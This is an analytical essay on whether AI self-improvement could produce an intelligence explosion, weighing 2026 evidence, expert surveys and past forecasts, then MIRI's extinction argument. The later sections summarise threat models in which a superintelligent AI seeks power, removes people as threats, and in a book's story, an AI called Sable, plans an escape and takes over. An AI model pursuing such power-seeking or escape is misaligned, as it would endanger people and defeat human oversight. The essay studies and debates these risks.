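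Events in the autumn made Cunningham and Rush's assessment of mathematics out of date. In August, they had thought the most famous lists of open problems too sparse to show any trend, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 26 years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic posted another proof, signed by Claude, that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem.

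These proofs are strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. They are much weaker evidence of a feedback loop, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't make the next model cheaper to train, and because computers can check mathematics more easily than almost any other work. Still, the proofs make it less likely that models are too weak to find better algorithms. Money, secrecy and the cost of running experiments look like better explanations for the flat lines in August, and secrecy would hide the discoveries that matter most.

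The Remote Labor Index covers messier work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and people judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score.

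Part of this rapid rise comes from using a percentage scale. In the formula behind the ECI, one unit of ability raises a score from 2.5% to 6.5% near the bottom but from 50% to 73% in the middle. Even so, the gain in thirteen months is very large. Because people judged the work, it also counts against the idea that AI improves only where a computer can grade the results. However, freelance projects have a brief and a finished product, which many jobs don't.

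### Naam's case for diminishing returns

In September, the futurist Ramez Naam set out the fullest recent case against an explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and that progress will be extremely fast compared with other technologies. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the model he draws on, by Cunningham and colleagues, that puts the loop's current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, well below their own estimate of 0.56.

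Naam argues that maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. On the ECI, tripling training compute is associated with a gain of about seven points, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to a 23-fold increase in compute. The next 20 points would need another 23-fold increase. Steady gains on the index can therefore hide steeply diminishing returns.

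Whether returns to training compute appear to diminish depends on how capability is measured. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does. A higher score probably means a better model, but nobody can say how much better. The same models seem to show increasing returns when measured by time horizon instead of the ECI, since the horizon has grown about tenfold a year while training compute has grown three- to fourfold. Neither curve by itself can show whether returns are really diminishing.

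This objection weakens Naam's estimate of the loop's strength less than it weakens his argument from the curve. The estimate multiplies the ECI points gained per tripling of efficiency by the extra research done per point, so the points cancel. Stretching one part of the ECI would change both numbers but not their product. The remaining dispute is over how much AI speeds up research, which doesn't depend on the ECI's scale.

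*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), a follow-up published on 21 November, examines figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use among their own staff. Extrapolating METR's chart from ECI scores gives September's best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at roughly 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models in both sets of data, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold.

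Those gaps are too large to dismiss, and they fit METR's finding that agents do worse on messy work, but they may overstate how far the models fall short. One criticism Naam lists concerns impossible tasks. If one request in five can't be met as asked, because the idea is wrong or a file is missing, no model can succeed 80% of the time, however capable it is. The internal figures are also weak evidence about self-improvement unless one knows how much research consists of short tasks that AI does well.

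METR's November report, published after Naam's September essay, is the best evidence against his range. A loop with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would eventually make algorithms improve only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as they would without it. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a considerably larger effect, if AI caused most of the speed-up. Naam replies that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, and he considers that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the others. His range fits Google DeepMind's steady pace well but is probably too low for Anthropic, although METR's figure is also compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself.

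### Money, jobs and output

AI companies' revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Combined growth can speed up like this even if each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing company makes up an increasing share of the total. For example, if one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and the other has 10% and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

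Todd also watches the price of renting AI chips. It used to fall about 30% a year, but it rose 30% in the four months before he wrote. Better algorithms could raise the price by letting each chip do more valuable work. A surge of customers for coding agents would also raise it, so the price alone isn't enough to distinguish an intelligence explosion from growing commercial demand.

The labour market shows only faint signs of acceleration. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Companies have blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs in three and a half years, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than one million people American employers lay off in an ordinary month.

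Hiring may be the better indicator. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because companies never filled the posts. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, but the pre-pandemic trend is a shaky baseline.

A modest effect from AI would show up slowly in productivity, meaning output per hour worked. Suppose AI saves a quarter of the time on tasks that fill a tenth of all working hours. The same output then takes 2.5% fewer hours. If that saving arrives over three years, it adds less than 1% a year to productivity, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. A doubling of world output in four years, as Christiano predicted, would be unmistakable, and nothing like it has happened.

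### Why the economy can lag behind

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this lag to last. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the whole factory around electric power. Similarly, they argue, a new AI method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step limits how fast AI can spread, especially where mistakes are dangerous. People who infer rapid social change from benchmark scores ignore these limits.

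This has described the economy well so far, but it has an obvious gap as an argument against an intelligence explosion, because AI could be used to improve AI software without first spreading through the economy. An AI company can use its newest model to improve the next one on its own chips, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt anything. Its few thousand employees are among the keenest users of AI anywhere and adopt new models within weeks. At Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the code.

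The self-improvement loop still depends on customers, whose money pays for the chips. If they adopt AI slowly, the money may run out before the loop becomes self-sustaining. Slow adoption could therefore limit an intelligence explosion, especially one lasting several years, but it can't rule out a burst that runs for a few months on chips the companies already own.

Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities helps explain why the signs point in different directions. Better algorithms improve narrow capabilities much more than the broad ones on which most of the economy relies. A model that attempts a million proofs or programs can learn from clear feedback on each one, but when a model advises a manager on whom to promote, it may take years to see whether the advice was good, and even then people may disagree.

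AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that American employers report little unusual. The quiet economy would not be good evidence against an intelligence explosion, because it reflects AI's broad capabilities, while the self-improvement loop depends first on narrow ones. The proof would not be a sign of imminent superintelligence either, since superintelligence has to be broad.

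## What researchers expect, and how past predictions turned out

The evidence leaves a lot of room for judgement, and the people who build AI have seen more of it than anyone else. How much weight their opinions deserve depends on who was surveyed, how the questions were worded, and how accurate earlier forecasts on the subject have been.

### Where AI researchers disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

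The interviewees agreed less than this suggests. Doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, and computing power was the limit people mentioned most often. Researchers at AI companies mostly thought that incremental work would lead to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Fifteen people distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI could easily produce ideas and that telling good ones from bad would be the hard part. Their prediction fits the agents that wrote papers in August 2026, which started with reasonable ideas but failed to detect when those ideas had stopped working.

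Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that the companies depend on investors and so have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Researchers also face social pressure in both universities and companies. One PhD student said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", whereas company staff said their leaders encouraged such discussions. People who already believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for the companies. The split may therefore reflect inside knowledge or only who chooses to work where, and 25 interviews can't separate the two explanations.

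The most useful part of the study may be its list of what participants said would change their minds. One company researcher was waiting for AI to complete 40-hour tasks. He thought this might take until spring 2027, after five more doublings in task length at four months each. In November 2026, METR reported AI completing tasks of about that length. A professor wanted to see 10,000 lines of code with no mistakes. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer than that, although it is not the ordinary software the professor had in mind. Someone at a non-profit suggested a tenfold uplift for AI researchers, which Cotra thinks Anthropic may now have. No AI has publicly met another milestone, which was to propose the next major training method and show that it works on a large model. It would be worth asking the same 25 people again.

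New evidence may not bring the two sides together, however. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

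- AI does a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and progress explodes.
- AI does a growing share of the research, but the results don't pay for further gains, and progress fizzles out.
- AI does some kinds of work and never masters others, so the remaining human work sets the pace.
- AI takes over existing tasks, but progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

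People who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can both keep their view when the evidence goes against it. Those who expect an explosion can treat any weakness in today's models as a temporary problem with the tools. Those who expect a plateau can say that AI has automated only the tasks that are easy to describe and grade, so fast progress just means that research reaches the remaining hard tasks sooner. The doubled pace at Anthropic, for instance, is compatible with all four pictures and is evidence only against the view that AI would make little difference to research.

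Toner and colleagues suggest some observations that would help more. One is whether people at AI companies keep finding new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, which would be evidence for the fourth picture. Another is whether AI is getting better at learning new tasks from little data. That would bear on another dispute at the workshop, about what happens after AI research is automated. Some participants thought it self-evident that an AI able to do AI research could do most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of fresh data and slow trial and error in each new field. The participants nevertheless broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should prepare for one.

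### Surveys and forecasting panels

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In late 2023, AI Impacts and university researchers questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question set out the argument for an intelligence explosion, defined as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster. Just over half of those who answered it thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

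Other answers in the same survey are a reason for caution about that result. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When asked about every *occupation* instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it is 69 years later. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had already warned of large framing effects in such surveys.

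Researchers have since put more precise questions to smaller panels. METR (2025) asked 8 AI experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions, how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When told to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed. The groups differed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, the median expert gave a probability above 18% and the median superforecaster one below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they were told to suppose a tenfold acceleration.

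With 18 participants, these medians could easily have come out differently, but the pattern makes sense. Much of the apparent disagreement about an intelligence explosion seems to be about how quickly better software would change the physical world.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the choice of who answers it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a monthly panel of AI experts, initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. But the question had asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled that scenario, not how likely the scenario was. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out. In an earlier survey, it asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median was 5%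 when they answered in percentages but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X".

### A warning from 22 authors

The paper by Chan and colleagues is also a statement of expert opinion, and it has drawn attention partly because of who wrote it. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have each won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Four of the authors have ties to AI companies. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz works at Microsoft, and the economist Anton Korinek works at both the University of Virginia and Anthropic.

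Chan and colleagues are most confident about automation. They expect AI to do most of the work of AI research within a few years, and perhaps all of it. In an endnote, they estimate that if the recent trend in time horizons continues, by mid-2028 AI would be able to complete research projects that take several months.

They are much more careful about the explosion itself and give no probability for it. They say the evidence "suggests that it could" happen, but call that evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. They say AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the level needed, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1 and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. They add that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulators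 take time.

Because the paper gives no probability for an intelligence explosion, someone who puts the chance at 10% could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 90%, since both could agree that governments should prepare. The paper therefore shows that some very eminent people think an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, which is a good reason not to dismiss the idea as science fiction, but it doesn't show that they expect one.

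Clark, one of the company authors, went further when writing for himself in May. He wrote in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that he now believed AI research would be automated from end to end. He said he had reached this conclusion reluctantly and felt dwarfed by its implications.

Four authors work for companies that gain when people believe AI is about to become enormously powerful. But the paper calls for mandatory reporting, outside auditors and possible limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, all of which would restrict those same companies. Heavy regulation could still suit companies that are already ahead, and Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a government might slow down everyone except a favoured firm. On balance, the financial motive seems a weak reason to discount this paper, though it is a better reason to discount a company's forecasts about its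 own products.

### The older prophecies

Few people have attached a date to the singularity, and those who did mostly chose dates that were too early.

| Prediction | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: more likely than not, people will build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | 1965 | Failed |
| Vinge: the technological means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years | 1993 | Failed, on a natural reading |
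| Yudkowsky: his group's AI will surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Failed |
| Kurzweil: machines will match human intelligence by 2029 | 2005, and earlier | Three years left |
| Kurzweil: the singularity will come in 2045 | 2005 | Nineteen years left |

Nothing close to an ultraintelligent machine existed in 2000, which suggests that Good's probability was much too high. He said only that such a machine was more probable than not, so its absence alone would not show that his estimate was unreasonable.

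Vinge's deadline passed in 2023, the year of GPT-4, when the best systems could manage AI research tasks of a few seconds. His phrase "technological means" is vague enough that a determined defender could say the means existed by then, in the transformer and enough chips, and that people hadn't finished using them. Vinge also gave a wider range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 is still four years away. Of the predictions whose main date has passed, his came closest.

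Yudkowsky's prediction was the worst, because he was predicting the work of his own small team and missed by far more than he allowed for. He made it in his early twenties and has since disowned his writing from that period. In 1999 he had also expected transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010. These errors are a good reason to ignore any date he gives with confidence, but they matter less for his later arguments, in which he says little about dates.

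Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 looked eccentric for a long time but no longer does. He tied it to the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a demanding version by 2029. Language models already pass short versions. His prediction for 2045 is far more extreme. He expected the non-biological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Success in 2029 would do little to support this, because a machine could match people without vastly exceeding them.

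All three failed predictions were about how soon people could build a machine as intelligent as themselves. They are a strong reason to distrust predicted dates, but they provide hardly any evidence for or against the idea that such a machine would then improve itself in a feedback loop.

AI companies have begun making dated predictions too. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. This now looks less far-fetched in mathematics than it did, but nobody has shown an AI with such abilities in most disciplines, and Anthropic's models still need people for the most important parts of model training. A few months remain, but the prediction will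 probably fail.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In it, AI systems automate coding and then AI research, leading to a misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said at the time that this was faster than their median forecast, but close to the timeline most of them considered the single most likely.

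Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the future. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says that a reader who missed the date could have taken it for a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the following four years. Alexander was promoting a joint project, so his praise counts for somewhat less, but OpenAI did hire Kokotajlo a year after the essay appeared.

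The authors have revised their expectations several times, and they have done so in public.

| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | News reports give the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously and 2034 for superintelligence |
| February 2026 | Measurable progress is running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75% |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
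| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The authors of the update all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The changes look somewhat tidier than they were because the milestones differ. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. A superhuman AI researcher is the same idea applied to research, and is harder to build. The January figures, from the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, are later than the late-2029 date Kokotajlo himself held at about that time.

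In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures with reality in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had averaged 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the average combined measures as different as benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. Uplift, the quantity that drives the scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level. Some of the political predictions had also not come true. The scenario has China merging its AI projects into a single national effort in mid-2026, but by August there was no sign that it had.

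METR's report on Anthropic reversed the earlier assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which would put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Under the most aggressive version of their model, made less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance.

They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Most of their simple methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on METR's figure or on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. When they used only the 1.7 in their full model, the median was February 2027. For that to happen, models that could not yet do the most important research alone would have to replace the whole research staff within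 three months of the forecast. Adding their estimate of a smaller speed-up in May gave later dates.

Forecasters should be willing to change their minds, but a forecast that moves by years because of one heavily redacted report was weakly supported to begin with, and it could move back if the next report's findings differ. The November update is best read as a careful account of what follows if METR is right about Anthropic, since it adds little evidence that METR is right.

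### Forecasts that were too low

Sceptics have also made bad predictions, and more of them in recent years. In 2012 Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. The typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way, and he concluded that the rest would take two to four centuries at that rate. Several of those fields have since come most of the way to human-level ability.

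The 2023 survey contains an even clearer error. It asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the median answer was 27 years, or about 2050. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis after three years. A mathematician guided the early stages of the proof, so it was not entirely a test of AI alone, but the estimate was still wrong by decades.

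In late 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Neither thought it likely, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. This counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, and it is one of the few cases where the two made comparable predictions.

Larger groups have done no better on some tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed, about five years early. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five where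 experts expected about two in 2026. Still, the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

Progress in 2026 also surprised people who follow AI full-time. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In April, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. His speed-up forecast may be less wrong than it appears. If Anthropic's overall pace rose only 1.4 times, which is consistent with the public evidence, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI's contribution was a factor of about 1.3, at the top of his range.

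Cotra's forecasts show how easily people overcorrect. In January she guessed that the best models would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. After a new model reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. In November METR estimated the best models' time horizon at about a working week. Her January guess was too low and the revised one looks too high, although METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

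Epoch AI looked at predictions that people in the field had made for 2025 and found that the median was mostly right on benchmarks of AI research. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would come to care about AI. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their success on benchmarks gives that date only a little support, because extrapolating a test score by one year is much easier than forecasting human-level ability in everything.

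Long-range predictions of superhuman machines have therefore set dates that were too early, while recent predictions about particular skills have mostly been too cautious. A person can be badly wrong about when AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that winning one is a long way from superintelligence. Sceptics who keep underestimating how well AI will do on tests should give up the idea that it is about to stall, but they don't have to accept that it will improve itself in a self-sustaining loop.

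### How much opinion should count

Expert opinion on this subject changes much faster than the evidence. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours says experts became excited about short timelines in early 2025, grew sceptical later that year, and by early 2026 were suddenly predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. It observed that AI itself had meanwhile "gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month".

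The samples are also selective. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 157 either declined or didn't answer. Ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts, some made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who dismiss the subject rarely agree to spend an hour discussing it. The large 2023 survey is less selective, but most of the people invited to take part didn't reply either.

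A less obvious problem is that the same people contributed to several of these documents. Greenblatt co-wrote the CSET report, commented on the paper by Chan and colleagues, and helped Cotra with her essay on Anthropic. Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote the Chan paper, which cites his work as evidence, and the November update of *AI 2027* uses a method he developed. Thomas Larsen worked on both *AI 2027* and the CSET report. This overlap is not improper, because few people have studied the question closely, but five documents that agree represent perhaps two or three independent opinions.

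Expertise in building AI may not help much with the central question, which is whether returns to research will hold up over the next ten doublings of efficiency. Researchers at AI companies know better than anyone how much the latest model helped this month, but that question is closer to economics, and nobody has experience of it. Their modest opinions therefore deserve the most weight: that AI now does a large part of the research, that an intelligence explosion is possible, and that the companies should publish more. Experts disagree so widely about how likely an explosion is that their opinions mainly give a reason not to be certain either way.

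More of the predictions now have dates than ever before. *AI 2027* predicts a superhuman AI researcher next year, and OpenAI's stated goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that AI will complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. The period for METR's question about a threefold acceleration ends before 2029, the year of Kurzweil's deadline. If AI companies still employ thousands of researchers in 2029 to do work that their models can't, the people who expected an intelligence explosion will have a much worse record than they have today.

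## Accepting AI progress while rejecting MIRI's mission

Belief in an intelligence explosion and support for MIRI are loosely connected, though people often treat them as a single position. MIRI's own history is evidence of this, because the organisation began by trying to make superintelligence arrive sooner.

### From speeding up AI to stopping it

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In a strategy update, MIRI explains that its first goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to what people now call alignment.

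From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built a community through the website LessWrong and an annual Singularity Summit. After changing its name in 2013, it concentrated on the mathematics of alignment. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes MIRI's mission at that stage as developing "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems". In 2017 MIRI began a second programme that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed".

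In 2023 MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication over research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It now wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. On its website, MIRI calls stopping all AI development "the only reasonable response" until someone solves alignment.

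MIRI doesn't want the halt to last forever and would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would first enhance human intelligence, perhaps by running simulated brains on computers, and then leave alignment to those smarter people.

Hardly anyone objects to preventing human extinction. MIRI's critics dispute its forecast that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, oppose the halt it recommends, or doubt that MIRI is the right organisation to support.

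### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for its critics to answer. For MIRI, the nearest thing is the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The MIRI researcher Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, quotes a summary by the reviewer Peter Wildeford, which comes to roughly this:

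1. People can build superintelligence and eventually will.
2. Developers grow AI by training it, and don't understand the result well enough to give it the values they want.
3. Training for general competence gives an AI goals of its own, which won't match human values.
4. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, gather resources and remove threats, including people.
5. Humanity gets only one chance, because the first failure with an AI strong enough to take over is final.
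6. So if anyone builds superintelligence with foreseeable methods, everyone dies.
7. Governments should therefore halt all large-scale AI development, everywhere and at once.

The earlier premises don't show that a halt could work or that it would do more good than the alternatives, and the case for a halt needs both. The conclusion that everyone dies also requires every premise before it to be nearly certain. Harms separates that conclusion from any claim about dates, since the authors describe the deaths as "an easy call" but don't say the same about when superintelligence will arrive.

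### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

Wildeford's list mentions neither a feedback loop nor a fast takeoff. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, nevertheless thought that all of it depended on an intelligence explosion, and complained that the introduction gave the idea only two sentences. Harms agrees that MIRI has talked about intelligence explosions since its earliest days, but says the book doesn't need one. In its story of a takeover, an AI called Sable can't improve itself much until it has defeated humanity. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way on purpose.

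In the discussion below his post, Collier conceded that she had overstated her point and made a narrower one. Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night and comes up with a workable escape plan, which no earlier model had managed. Without such a sharp break, she argued, people could use what they had learned from earlier systems to contain the dangerous one. Another reader replied that only about three technical advances separate Sable from its predecessors, and that one might say much the same of GPT-5 and GPT-4.

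*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question posted on LessWrong, points out that Collier was not alone. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2025) observes that the world that builds superintelligence will already have much more powerful AI than today's, and researchers who are used to seeing their systems cause unintended harm. He thinks the book barely discusses this. One commenter made a similar complaint about MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate introduction to the extinction case, which they thought "effectively leans on very fast takeoff speeds".

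Harms answers with the analogy of an asteroid that astronomers have only just noticed. Engineers have learned a lot from earlier space missions that would help them deflect it, but they get only one attempt, and everyone dies if it fails.

Harms is right that, even with slow progress, nobody can be sure how an AI that could take over the world will behave until somebody has built one. But the chance that it will behave well depends on how closely earlier systems resemble it, and progress in small steps makes the resemblance closer. Harms argues that the resemblance might still fail, because an AI too weak to win has no reason to try and so might behave well until it was strong enough. He admits that this is a hard call, though, so it can't support near certainty. The case that superintelligence would be very dangerous therefore doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. The claim that everyone would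 die holds only if something makes the lessons from earlier systems useless, and a fast takeoff is the most obvious candidate.

### Doubting the loop, or its speed

Someone can accept claim 1, that AI has advanced a great deal, without accepting the claims that follow if they credit people with the progress. Salvaggio argues that gains from training on checkable problems don't show that models are improving in the other ways self-improvement would require. He compares copies of one model running in a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, and argues that they would keep amplifying the same choices until only noise was left.

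This warning is fair for a loop with no people in it, but AI companies don't run one. Their staff and experiments keep supplying new information, and METR found that AI was probably already speeding up the work at Anthropic. That makes it hard to accept only claim 1. But one can easily accept claim 2, that AI speeds up AI research, and reject claim 3, that the speed-up sustains itself. Naam does, because he thinks the loop is far too weak and will fade without ever more resources.

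MIRI can correctly reply that human engineers might build superintelligence without any feedback loop. In the book's story, the trouble starts when a company discovers a new way to turn computing power into ability. To reject MIRI's forecast, a sceptic also has to argue that human effort will stall, or will take so long that the danger is remote.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses self-improvement as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. But an idea's age is not evidence against it, and he doesn't say which innovations are missing. Some confident claims about what language models will never do have also proved wrong.

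The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends a more careful position, "responsible AI scepticism", in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: within a few years AI will automate most AI research and greatly speed it up, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. Each prediction covers the direction, speed and scale of change.

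Williams is broadly sympathetic to doubts about speed and scale, starting from the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics he considers responsible expect self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be patchier and less powerful, and social change to be more gradual. They don't call today's systems fancy auto-complete or assume that human minds work in some way that no machine could copy. Williams counts Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, among them.

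He is equally interested in the limits of this scepticism. He knows of no conclusive argument for it, so a responsible sceptic must accept that the other side might be right. He thinks societies should give heavy weight to that possibility in their decisions. The best sceptical arguments also don't dispute the direction of AI progress. If AI is heading towards systems far more capable than people, only more slowly, MIRI's premises will still apply when those systems arrive.

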